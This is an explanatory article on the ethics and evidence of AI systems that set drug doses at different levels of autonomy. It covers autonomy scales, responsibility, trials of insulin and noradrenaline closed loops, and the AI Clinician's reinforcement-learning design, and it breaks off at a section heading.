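# The ethics of letting AI set drug doses, at each level of autonomy

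## What levels of autonomy can an AI have over a drug dose?

AI dosing systems are programs that calculate how much of a drug a patient should receive, and in some cases deliver it. They matter most for drugs with no single right dose, such as insulin, anaesthetics and the drugs that maintain blood pressure in intensive care. These need adjusting to the individual patient, sometimes every few minutes, and too little or too much can kill. Some programs suggest a dose to a doctor, and others control a pump directly. The first schemes that let an AI renew or issue prescriptions have now begun.

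Doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how letting AI set drug doses affects the patient's consent, the clinician's job and responsibility when a patient is harmed. Much of the disagreement depends on the AI's level of autonomy, meaning how far it decides and acts on a dose without a human's approval. A program that displays a suggested dose raises different problems from a pump that runs overnight with nobody watching, and an objection to the pump may not apply to the program.

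### The parts of a dosing decision

Setting a drug dose involves several decisions. Someone chooses the drug and sets the target, which is the measurable state the drug should produce, such as a certain blood pressure or a range of blood glucose. Someone then chooses a starting dose, titrates it (adjusts it step by step according to the patient's response), and eventually decides to stop. A hospital can hand any one of these decisions to software and keep the rest.

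The parts can divide in odd ways. d-Nav is a phone app from the American company Hygieia for adults with type 2 diabetes, and NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes*, from the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, describes it as mainly for people on insulin who miss their glucose targets. The American regulator cleared it in 2019, and Innolitics' *d-Nav System* reproduces the clearance summary. A clinician chooses the treatment plan, the type of insulin and the starting dose. The patient enters glucose readings, or a linked meter sends them, and the app returns the next dose. The target range comes with the device. When the readings call for a change of dose, the new dose goes to the patient "without concurrence from the prescriber", though the software keeps most changes within 20% up or down and stops titrating if values exceed set thresholds.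 So the clinician has the drug and the start, the manufacturer has the target, the software has the titration, and the patient holds the syringe. It is hard to point to anyone in this arrangement who makes *the* dosing decision. (The app runs on fixed rules, and some people would hesitate to call that AI. The question of who approves a change is the same either way.)

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022), which interviewed 26 patients, staff, developers and regulators about AI-controlled infusion pumps, describes three versions of the same hospital insulin infusion. In the manual version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programmes the pump, and later adjusts the rate when the clinical protocol indicates it. In the automated version, barcodes replace the hand checks, the pump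 programmes itself and selects its own rate limits, and the nurse steps in only if something in the patient's record, such as a steroid prescription, makes the standard protocol likely to fail. In the autonomous version, the system also picks the protocol, measures glucose continuously, and works out a protocol specific to the patient within preset limits.

Even a nurse who changes the rate by hand is following rules that somebody else wrote. Hospitals delegated titration long before they had AI. An autonomous pump removes the person between the measurement and the change of rate, and lets software select and revise the rules.

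### A five-level scale

*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scale that fits drug dosing most directly. It used self-driving cars as a parallel and gave a drug example for each level. Several of the researchers had worked on the AI Clinician, an algorithm that suggests doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis (University of York, *Safety of the AI clinician*).

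| Level | The AI's part | Example with a drug | Final decision and burden of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | Suggests a decision | Clinicians can look at the AI's recommendation | Human |
| 2 | Decides, under permanent human oversight | The AI changes the doses while doctors keep checking | Human |
| 3 | Decides without continuous oversight, with a human as backup | The AI changes the doses and can alert staff when it is very uncertain | AI |
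| 4 | Decides with no human backup | The AI changes the dose alone | AI |

The scale comes from safety engineering, and each level places different demands on the software. Festor and colleagues require relatively little at level 1, because the clinical team should be able to work without the AI, so a malfunction should do little damage. This holds only if clinicians notice bad advice. At level 3, the system must also recognise situations in which its output might be inappropriate, and a human must be available quickly enough for the task. At level 4, the system must handle every situation within its scope of use.

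In 2021 Festor and colleagues called level 4 unrealistic for drug administration with the technology of the time. That judgment does not establish what current systems can do. They also doubted whether level 4 would ever be desirable in health care, and better software alone does not resolve that doubt.

### One patient at each level

This example follows a patient in septic shock. A severe infection has relaxed the blood vessels, so blood pressure has fallen and the organs are getting too little blood. A pump continuously infuses noradrenaline, which tightens the vessels and raises the pressure. The drug acts within a minute or two and wears off within minutes, so a wrong rate shows quickly. The doctor wants a mean arterial pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury, a common starting target. The details that follow are illustrative, and the times are rough.

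At level 0, the doctor sets the target and a nurse at the bedside changes the rate. The nurse checks the effect on a monitor that shows the pressure continuously, with its alarms as a backup. The nurse can correct a mistake within seconds because they are still at the pump.

At level 1, a screen also shows a suggested rate. The doctor still sets the target and the nurse changes the rate, and either of them can check the suggestion or ignore it. The suggestion has no effect until a human acts on it, so there is no machine action to interrupt. This can cause a dangerous delay if the suggestion is good but the nurse is busy with somebody else.

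At level 2, the pump adjusts the rate itself to hold the pressure the doctor chose. A clinician watches throughout and can take over within seconds, provided they are actually paying attention. Festor and colleagues place prototype closed loops for surgery at this level. A closed loop repeatedly measures the patient, computes a dose and delivers it, without a human in each cycle. These prototypes control sedation or blood pressure during an operation while an anaesthetist supervises continuously.

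At level 3, the doctor sets the target, and probably a maximum rate, then goes to see other patients. The pump adjusts the rate, and nobody watches the infusion continuously. If the blood pressure stops responding as the software predicts, an alarm sounds, and somebody has to hear it, reach the bed, and work out what the pump has been doing and why. That could easily take several minutes, which is long for a drug whose effect changes in one or two. A delay that would be tolerable for an app adjusting insulin over days could be disastrous here.

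At level 4 the pump keeps running with nobody to alert, and by definition no human can step in, even slowly. This is hard to picture on an intensive care ward, which is full of staff, but easier to imagine on a medical evacuation with no trained person aboard. The scale doesn't specify who sets the target. A doctor might have chosen it in advance, or the software might choose the target as well as the dose.

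In this example the doctor keeps control of the target from level 0 through level 3. The levels are defined by who acts on the dose and who watches, and hardly at all by who decides what the dose is for. Festor and colleagues seem to have noticed this gap. To explain why the surgical loops belong at level 2, they cite both the supervising anaesthetist and the fact that the clinician specifies the amount of drug wanted in the body. They then write that autonomy arises when a system is *not* working to a precise human specification, which is a different measure from the one in their table. A pump that holds a prescribed pressure with nobody in the room has little freedom over aims but a lot over actions, while the reverse is true of a suggestion tool that has learned its own definition of a good outcome.

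### The responsibility column

The last column of the table combines two claims. The first, that the AI makes the final decision from level 3 upward, is at least a fair description of what happens at the pump. The second, that the burden of responsibility moves with that decision, is much stronger, and Festor and colleagues state it without arguing for it.

Whether it could be true depends on which kind of responsibility they mean. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, quote a European ethics body that separates several senses of the word, and three of them are enough for dosing:

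- Moral responsibility is being a fit target for praise or blame for what one did or failed to do.
- Accountability is the obligation to give an account of what happened and why.
- Legal liability is the obligation in law to compensate for damage.

In ordinary cases, a person or institution can be liable or accountable without being at fault. For example, a hospital can owe compensation for a pump failure that was nobody's fault, and a nurse may have to account for her actions on a night when she did everything right.

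Once these senses are separated, it is unclear what the entry "AI" means. A pump has no money to pay damages, and it is disputed whether software can be a fit target for blame. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous AI in health care as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. They would therefore put a company where the table has "AI". The definition of level 3 doesn't settle which answer is right, because it covers who is watching the patient, not who should answer for a harm, so the column is best read as a hypothesis.

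### Other scales, and systems that land differently on them

Festor and colleagues cite an earlier scale for medical AI, published by Bitterman and colleagues in 2020, which also has five levels. Verdicchio and Perin, who discuss the earlier scale, argue against fully automated systems in medicine, which would rule out the top level of both scales. Other classifications have fewer levels. Braun and colleagues (2021) distinguish three types of clinical decision support. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, also has three classes: systems that suggest decisions, systems that make decisions but ask for human input in certain cases, and full automation. The middle class is close to Festor's level 3. Level 2, where the human watches all the time without being asked, seems to have no obvious place in this classification.

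These differences are mostly a matter of where to cut. Two other schemes measure something else altogether.

The SAM project, a British study of the safety of autonomous infusion pumps, adapted the car industry's 0-to-5 scale. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) puts the current "smart" pump, which automatically checks such things as the identity of the drug and the patient, at level 2. Level 5, the top of the scale, is an insulin pump that starts from a clinical guideline and modifies it as it learns how the patient responds. Both pumps rank lower on Festor's scale, which is based on how far the human has withdrawn, not on what the pump can do or learn. The insulin pump is at level 3 because it acts without continuous oversight and has a human as backup. It stays within programmed rate limits, and in one scenario it predicts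 that it will lose control of the patient's glucose, raises an alarm and hands over to a nurse. The smart pump hardly reaches level 1, because it checks a dose that a human chose and makes no dosing decision itself.

The American Medical Association classifies software as part of maintaining the codes that American clinicians use to report their services for payment. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. *Assistive* software presents relevant data without deriving a score or a classification. *Augmentative* software derives such a measure but draws no conclusion. *Autonomous* software interprets the measures by itself and reaches a conclusion, and it has three levels. At level I, it recommends a specific treatment, which a physician has to accept or reject. At level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At level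 III, the software starts the action and continues unless a physician intervenes.

The American Medical Association therefore counts a program as autonomous even if it only recommends a noradrenaline rate, provided it reaches the recommendation independently. Festor and colleagues would put the same program on the lowest level that involves any AI. A hospital manager who reads "autonomous" on a billing form and a safety engineer who reads "level 1" could picture different products while discussing the same one.

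The highest level in the American scheme also allows less autonomy than Festor's. The earlier wording, in the American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025), required only that a physician take the initiative to contest what a level III system had started. The new text requires physicians to oversee the system and review its performance, typically over several interventions. The scheme has no class for a system without human oversight. This limit has some practical importance because the scheme is in regular use. The American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes classified under it, including insulin dosing.

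d-Nav is harder to place than any of these. Jotup's *Hygieia announces new CPT codes for autonomous insulin dose titration*, a repost of the manufacturer's press release, connects the app with two billing codes. One of them, in the listing of AAPC's *CPT® 0741T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System*, covers a "remote autonomous algorithm–based recommendation system". "Autonomous" and "recommendation" sit in the same phrase, which makes sense under a scheme that looks at output. On Festor's scale the answer depends on who counts as the human. The patient sees a suggested dose and decides whether to inject it, which is level 1. But if the human has to be a clinician, then no clinician approves the change or continually checks it, and the app looks much more like level 3. Festor and colleagues wrote with hospital staff in mind, and their definitions do not resolve the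 case.

### What one number leaves out

Festor and colleagues note that a system's autonomy can be assessed only with respect to its task and environment. One hospital unit may therefore want different levels for different tasks. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (2025), a study of intensive care, proposes partial automation for prescribing and a higher level for analysing medical data. A patient in such a unit would learn very little from being told that it uses "level 2 AI", because the level depends on the task.

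Autonomy and risk tend to rise together, but the level of autonomy doesn't measure risk. Festor and colleagues point out that an AI failing to mow a lawn has very different consequences from one failing to keep a car in its lane. With drugs, too, a level 3 loop that can adjust an infusion only slightly, within tight limits, may well be safer than a level 1 tool that suggests a tenfold overdose to a tired doctor. Regulation based on level alone would still be stricter with the loop.

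*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in clinical care, recommends replacing the single autonomy label with separate reports on four things: what the robot can sense, plan and execute; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and stays accountable. The last is probably the most useful for dosing, because it brings back the question of who sets the target.

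A system's level of autonomy on the ward can also differ from the level set in hospital policy. Sujan and colleagues (2020) found that intensive care nurses sometimes give a drug before anyone has prescribed it and get the prescription from the doctor afterwards, which breaks the protocol but keeps the unit running. Staff will presumably adapt to a dosing pump in the same way. Level 2 requires someone to check continually, but a patient in intensive care can have six to twelve infusions running at once, according to the 2022 study. If the nurse checks the noradrenaline pump only every 15 minutes, the infusion is running at level 3 regardless of the policy, and the pump may not have been designed to recognise its own uncertainty. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) identifies this kind of lapse, in which clinicians have the authority to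 interrupt the AI but don't use it, as the main risk at the level where AI first acts under supervision.

The word "autonomy" can cause confusion because medical ethics already uses it for two other things: patient self-determination, which is the patient's right to decide about their own treatment, and clinical discretion, which is the clinician's freedom to judge a case and depart from advice. Giving an AI more autonomy doesn't necessarily reduce either. If a hospital disciplines doctors who reject a level 1 suggestion, they have less discretion than colleagues who may switch off a level 3 pump whenever they like. d-Nav changes the dose without involving the prescriber each time, but the patient still controls every injection. And the patient in septic shock may be too ill to decide anything about the noradrenaline, whether the AI is at level 0 or level 4.

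## How well do dosing systems perform at each level today?

Randomised trials have tested dosing software at levels 1, 2 and 3, mostly with insulin and noradrenaline. The software usually kept blood glucose in its target range at least as well as clinicians did, and blood pressure much better. The trials were too small and too short to show whether the software also prevented deaths or serious harm.

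The usual measure of performance is time in range, the share of monitored time that a reading spends between a lower and an upper limit. This is a surrogate outcome, meaning that it stands in for something that matters to patients, such as keeping their eyesight or leaving hospital alive. How well it does so varies by drug.

### Level 1: insulin doses that a clinician confirms

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested a machine-learning system on 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in the endocrinology wards of three Chinese hospitals. The system calculated insulin doses for half the patients, and endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses for the other half. Physicians had already picked each patient's insulin regimen, so the system only adjusted the doses. Every day it used the patient's glucose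 values and records to calculate doses for the next 24 hours, and a physician reviewed and confirmed them on the morning round.

Over five days, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre for 76.4% of the time in the software group and 73.6% in the specialists' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the software to 8.0 points better. This was a non-inferiority trial, and Ying and colleagues had decided in advance that the software could be up to 6 points worse and still count as acceptable. The whole interval was within that margin. The result supports the claim that the software was about as good as senior specialists, but not that it was better. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

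Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial came close to testing the software's own doses. It does not show how much the physicians' review helped. The eight rejected doses may have been dangerous, or the physicians may have been wrong to reject them. They may have accepted the rest because the advice was good or because they had stopped checking it. Telling which would require an experiment that deliberately includes wrong recommendations.

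The patients were also a favourable group. Ying and colleagues excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, infections, or surgery during their hospital stay. The trial also didn't cover patients on steroids, which raise blood glucose sharply and can make a standard insulin protocol fail.

The main earlier trial of this kind, ADVICE4U (Nimri and colleagues, 2020), lasted longer, at six months. In it, the NextDREAM Consortium (2020) compared a decision-support program called DreaMed Advisor with physicians from specialised academic diabetes centres. The patients were between 10 and 21 years old, had type 1 diabetes and used insulin pumps. Every three weeks, either the program or the physicians guided changes to each patient's pump settings. The program was non-inferior to the physicians on time in range. Later reviews report different sizes for the trial. *Utility and precision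 evidence of technology* gives 122 randomised participants, and *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* gives 108, with 54 in each arm. The second review also reports fewer severe adverse events with the program, but such events are too rare for a trial of either size to provide much evidence about them. The comparison was demanding because few patients outside a trial get a specialist's attention every three weeks.

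The evidence for language models is much weaker. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues used three prompts to ask freely available models for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys on continuous dialysis, which removes some of the drug along with the waste. The doses varied widely, were not reliably reproducible, and often conflicted with the published evidence. Some of the citations were invented. A model performed better in *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, where it was constrained by a hospital's written protocol for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted organ. The model mostly followed the protocol, and refining the prompt removed many of the clinically significant errors. But this was a simulation, and much of the better performance may be due to the protocol.

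One large randomised trial has tested language-model advice, though in general primary care and not dosing. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 facilities in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but the confidence interval included no effect. Treatment failure was so uncommon that even a trial of this size could not settle whether the model helped.

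### Level 2: closed loops for blood pressure

At level 2 the evidence on time in range is stronger. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviews six randomised trials of pumps that adjust noradrenaline automatically. The trials include one by Joosten and colleagues in 2021, in 30 patients having abdominal surgery, and another by the same group that year, of a system that also managed intravenous fluids.

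| Patients and year | Loop / manual | Who or what the loop competed with | Period observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock, coming off noradrenaline (2008) | 19 / 20 | Intensive care doctors | Until the drug stopped or the patient died |
| Abdominal surgery (2021) | 15 / 15 | Standard manual adjustment | The operation |
| Abdominal or orthopaedic surgery, with automated fluids (2021) | 19 / 19 | Manual care with set goals | The operation |
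| After cardiac surgery (2022) | 20 / 17 | Intensive care nurses | 2 hours |
| After high-risk abdominal surgery (2024) | 27 / 26 | Intensive care nurses | 2 hours |
| Severe brain injury (2024) | 6 / 12 | Intensive care nurses | 4 hours |

In every trial, humans set the target beforehand and the loop adjusted the dose to meet it. During operations, an anaesthetist was also in the room.

Five of the trials reported comparable measures of blood-pressure control. Patients on the loop spent 34 percentage points more of the time within the target range (confidence interval 20 to 47), or about 40 extra minutes over a two-hour observation. They spent 18 points less of the time with low blood pressure. The size of the benefit varied considerably between trials, as one might expect given their different controllers, targets and patients. Some of the advantage probably comes simply from more frequent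 adjustment, since a pump can change the rate continually while a nurse has other tasks.

Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no demonstrated benefit to patients' health. Time in intensive care did not differ significantly in any trial that reported it. The pooled risk ratio for major complications was 0.73, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the loop could prevent most major complications or triple them. The trials were far too small to show whether patients benefit. If 20% of patients die under manual control and a loop would cut that to 15%, a trial would need about 900 patients in each arm to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. These six trials had 215 patients in total.

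The evidence is thinner still for a patient in septic shock like the one in the earlier example. Only the 2008 trial enrolled such patients, and it tested how to wean them off noradrenaline, not how to hold their blood pressure steady through the worst of the illness. Patients on the loop had a median of 3 days out of intensive care in the first 28, against 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pooled results on blood pressure come mostly from surgical patients. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe them as coming entirely from surgical patients, but one of the five trials enrolled 18 patients with brain injuries. A newer system, aimed at this kind of shock, controls noradrenaline, a second blood-pressure drug and fluids together. Its proof-of-concept report, *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system* for short, describes tests in eight anaesthetised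 dogs.

Researchers have also tested closed loops for sedatives and muscle relaxants, and a 2024 review by Spataru and colleagues covered them alongside noradrenaline and insulin. Sedation is harder to control than blood pressure because nobody can measure unconsciousness directly. Monitors estimate it from the brain's electrical activity.

Hospitals prescribe and titrate oxygen like a drug, and a trial of automated oxygen dosing was larger than any of those for noradrenaline. According to HealthDay's *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients* (2026), researchers randomised 300 patients at four American hospitals to an automatic device or to adjustment by staff. The device kept patients in the target range 85% of the time, compared with 63% for staff. The article says this could speed recovery, but time in range cannot establish that. Whether the device ran at level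 2 or level 3 depends on how closely anyone watched it, and one of its selling points is that it frees nurses for other work. The researchers next want to try it in emergency transport and on the battlefield, where a medic may be too busy to watch it.

### Level 3: insulin at home

Automated insulin delivery is the most familiar case of software that doses without a clinician watching. A closed loop links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump and adjusts the dose every five to ten minutes. Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, say that the commercial systems improve glucose control and quality of life compared with conventional pumps. Ying and colleagues cite trials in which glucose control also improved in type 2 diabetes, but say that cost, complexity and patients' reluctance limit use of the systems.

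Most commercial systems are hybrids. The pump handles the background insulin, but the user has to announce meals and estimate their carbohydrate content, because glucose from food enters the blood faster than injected insulin can act. Researchers are trying to remove the need for meal announcements. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of AIDANET, a dosing system that runs on a small neural network and can work without them. Six adults with type 1 diabetes spent one week on AIDANET and one week on their usual commercial system. On AIDANET without announcements, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. A simplified mealtime dose raised this to 70.5%, so a little human input still seemed to help. The researchers monitored everyone remotely and ran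 no statistical tests, which is reasonable for a feasibility study, but the results are not evidence that AIDANET is better than the commercial systems.

Most people with type 1 diabetes worldwide inject insulin by hand and have no pump to automate, but software can still revise their doses every week or so. Kobayati and colleagues tested this for 12 weeks in 84 adults with poorly controlled glucose. Half used an app whose algorithm set new background and mealtime doses each week, and the other half used the same app only as a dose calculator. The algorithm's changes went straight to the patient, who could override them, but a clinician had to approve them first if they added up to more than 30%.

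The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. It fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.40 percentage points (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). Nobody had severe low glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid from too little insulin. The algorithm group reported more adverse events (22 against 4), but 12 of these were colds and similar infections.

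Time in range did not differ between the groups, although it and HbA1c are both supposed to track glucose control. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that daily injections leave glucose too variable for a trial of this size to detect a change, and that the older sensors they used were less accurate. Both explanations are plausible, but the HbA1c result still makes the system look better than the sensor data do. Three earlier randomised trials of similar systems, with 80, 37 and 54 participants, had found no improvement in glucose.

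It is also unclear how much the algorithm's intelligence contributed. It issued 504 recommendations, while the control group and their doctors made 65 changes to insulin settings in the same 12 weeks. A diligent nurse who phoned every patient weekly might have done as well. (That would still be a point in the software's favour, since few clinics can spare the nurse.)

In this trial, the clinical team reviewed 50 large changes and approved all of them unaltered. The patients, who had to inject the insulin, overrode 41 of the 504 recommendations, or about 8%. In the hospital trial by Ying and colleagues, physicians rejected about 1%. The patients' overrides suggest that people who inject their own insulin are a real safety check at home. The comparison can't show that patients are better checkers than clinicians, because the two trials used different systems and different patients.

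The most commonly cited trial in type 2 diabetes is a study of the d-Nav app by Bergenstal and colleagues (2019). According to Ying and colleagues, it showed better glucose control with the app plus clinicians than with clinicians alone. The app revised doses every one to four weeks, so patients had time to notice and report a poor dose before the next change. Nayak and colleagues (2023) used a voice assistant instead of a screen. According to *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes*, it "provided autonomous basal insulin management" (basal insulin is the slow-acting background dose). Rodrigues and colleagues list dose adjustment by conversational software among the approaches with promising results, including better adherence. If patients took their insulin more regularly because the software asked them about it every day, part of the benefit came from the conversation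 rather than the dose calculation.

### daGOAT: an algorithm that prescribes unless a physician objects

The insulin systems adjust a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm do the prescribing. In graft-versus-host disease, which can follow a transplant of blood stem cells, the donor's immune cells attack the recipient's body. Severe cases can be fatal. The patients had half-matched donors, typically close relatives. The algorithm, daGOAT, predicted each patient's risk and prescribed ruxolitinib, a drug that damps the immune response.

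BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, which reproduces the study's registry entry, lists 115 participants and a start date of January 2023. Patients at high predicted risk were to take 5 milligrams twice a day, and those at moderate risk half as much, until at least day 60 after the transplant. The plan allowed for halving or stopping the dose if a patient's infection-fighting white cells fell very low. So the algorithm sorted patients by risk and the protocol set a fixed dose for each group, whereas an insulin loop computes the dose itself.

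Physicians could veto a prescription in this trial, which LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, call the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing that they know of. How autonomous the system was depends on how physicians used the veto in practice. If a physician studied every prescription before the patient took the first tablet, the system was close to level 1, except that prescriptions went ahead unless vetoed. If physicians stepped in only when something looked wrong, it was closer to level 3. A count of vetoes alone could not show how closely physicians reviewed the prescriptions, just as the count of 752 adopted insulin doses could not show how closely those doses were reviewed.

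A study of this kind can show that an algorithm can prescribe in a working transplant unit without the staff rejecting it, but it is much harder to show that the algorithm chose well. Ruxolitinib can suppress the disease whoever prescribes it, so a low rate of disease might be due to the drug rather than the selection of patients. To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison group in which physicians choose who gets ruxolitinib, or in which everyone gets the same dose. With 115 participants, even a good comparison would leave considerable doubt about outcomes as infrequent as severe disease or death.

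### Simple controllers and learned models

The press and the companies call nearly all of these systems AI, but they work in very different ways. Several of the noradrenaline loops use proportional–integral–derivative control, a method that engineers apply to ovens and cruise control. The controller starts from the error *e*, which is the target minus the measurement, and combines three terms:

adjustment = (P × the current error) + (I × the error accumulated so far) + (D × how fast the error is changing)

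With a target of 65 and a reading of 58, the error is 7. The first term raises the noradrenaline in proportion to that error. The second raises it further if the shortfall has lasted, and the third limits the increase if the pressure is already recovering quickly. Engineers choose the constants P, I and D. The 2008 trial instead used fuzzy logic, which turns rules such as "if the pressure is a little low and falling, increase the rate slightly" into numbers. Neither method requires training the software on past patients' records.

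A learned model, such as the one Ying and colleagues tested, gets its settings from data. It can use many more features of a patient than a controller that follows one signal. However, no short formula describes its behaviour, and it may fail on patients unlike those in its training data.

Papers do not reliably label which dosing systems use AI. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Education and Management* describes the core of d-Nav as an event-driven machine-learning method, although the app that the American regulator cleared runs on fixed rules. Rodrigues and colleagues were stricter and excluded systems with fixed rules and no adaptive or learning component. They searched the literature up to July 2026 and included seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing.

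Some systems also use machine learning without relying on it to determine the dose. AIDANET's neural network imitates an older control algorithm while using about one three-hundredth of the memory. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small insulin doses were within about 0.03 units of the older algorithm's. The experiment in dogs used machine learning to estimate how much blood the heart was pumping, and an explicit model of the circulation to set the drug doses.

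The trials most clearly support fairly simple control software for dosing with little or no supervision, and learned models for giving advice that clinicians confirm. The good record of closed-loop noradrenaline systems is therefore weak evidence for letting a learned model control the same pump, a combination that would need separate testing.

### Why a fast loop is a special case

A feedback loop can work well with very little understanding of the patient. If a pump gives too much noradrenaline, blood pressure overshoots within a minute or two, the monitor detects it, and the next adjustment lowers the infusion rate. The correction doesn't depend on knowing why the error happened. But this works only if the drug's effect is measurable, appears soon after the dose, and does no lasting damage before the correction.

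Delay alone can make a simple feedback controller fail. Suppose a drug takes an hour to act, and the controller checks every five minutes and raises the dose whenever the reading is too low. It will have raised the dose twelve times before the first increase has any effect, and the other eleven will have yet to act. An impatient person who keeps adding doses makes the same mistake.

Injected insulin acts over several hours, so a safe calculation has to allow for insulin-on-board, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still working. Automated pumps can do this because they record what they have delivered. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models about children with type 1 diabetes and high glucose. The models sometimes advised more insulin without a clear warning to account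 for what was still active. How often this happened varied with the information given about recent meals and doses. A parent who followed such advice could cause dangerously low glucose a few hours later.

Some drug effects are hidden as well as slow. Several common medicines can injure the kidneys, and the standard blood marker may not rise until a day or more after the injury begins. Kane-Gill (2026), in *AI Alerts Did Not Reduce Kidney Events, With Sandra Kane-Gill, PharmD, MS*, presented a trial that tried to act before the marker rose. It randomised 38 groups of hospital services at eight hospitals. A deep-learning model predicted which patients were at risk, and pharmacists reviewed the predictions and intervened. Compared with a passive alert, this did not significantly reduce major kidney events within 30 days. The trial tested alerts and not automatic dosing, and the investigators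 think the alerts needed to arrive in real time and be easier to act on. Even so, predicting slow harm is not enough to prevent it, a problem that noradrenaline loops do not have.

With a preventive drug, there may be no signal to titrate against. If a transplant patient takes ruxolitinib and stays free of graft-versus-host disease, the dose may have been right, too high, or unnecessary, because some patients would have stayed well without it. The algorithm therefore cannot adjust the dose to that patient's response. It has to get the dose right in advance, using other patients' data, and researchers can check whether it did so only by comparing groups. A prevention trial yields one yes-or-no outcome per patient, weeks later, whereas a noradrenaline trial yields a continuous stream of readings from each patient within two hours.

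The AI Clinician learned its sepsis doses from hospital records, with survival as the goal. This made learning difficult because survival was recorded only once per patient, long after most of the doses, and also depended on everything else that happened during the stay.

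## Who decides what the dose should achieve?

Making survival the goal was also a value judgement. The AI Clinician's developers decided that its doses should keep as many patients as possible alive, rather than, say, protect their kidneys or get them home sooner. They made that choice before the software calculated anything, and every dose it suggests depends on it.

### From a goal to a dose

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The reward is a number the developers attach to outcomes. A program learning a video game might get a point for each enemy it shoots, and over millions of games it learns which moves earn the most points in each situation. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. If the developers had given points for staying alive instead,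 the same method would have produced a different policy.

No hospital would let a program learn which doses prevent deaths by experimenting on patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues therefore had the program in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) learn from past treatment. They developed it on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

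They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. For each block, they used 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign the patient to one of 750 states, which are groups of similar patients. They classed the treatment in each block as one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid (none, or one of four ranges) and five dose levels of vasopressors, blood-pressure drugs such as noradrenaline. Each record ended with a score of plus 100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and minus 100 if the patient had died.

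The researchers then counted how often each treatment in each state led to each possible next state. From these frequencies the program calculated a value, *Q*, for every treatment *a* in every state *s*:

Q(s, a) = the average, over possible next states s′, of [R(s′) + 0.99 × Q(s′, best treatment in s′)]

*R* is the reward, which is zero until the record ends in survival or death. The factor of 0.99 makes a later reward count slightly less than an earlier one. The calculation works backwards, giving high values first to states that usually end in survival, then to the states that usually lead to them. In each state, the program recommends the treatment with the highest *Q* among those that doctors had used reasonably often.

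Unlike the noradrenaline loops, the formula contains no target blood pressure. Blood pressure is one of the AI Clinician's 48 inputs, and any pressure is acceptable if it is associated with survival. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, present this as an advantage. They argue that loops only automate what doctors already attempt, and leave open which pressure to aim for and how to balance fluids against vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability, also says that a single pressure target for everyone with sepsis looks increasingly inappropriate. The AI Clinician therefore takes over the choice of target pressure, which doctors keep when they use a loop, and its developers have made the more basic choice to aim for survival on behalf of both doctor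 and patient.

### What the reward leaves out

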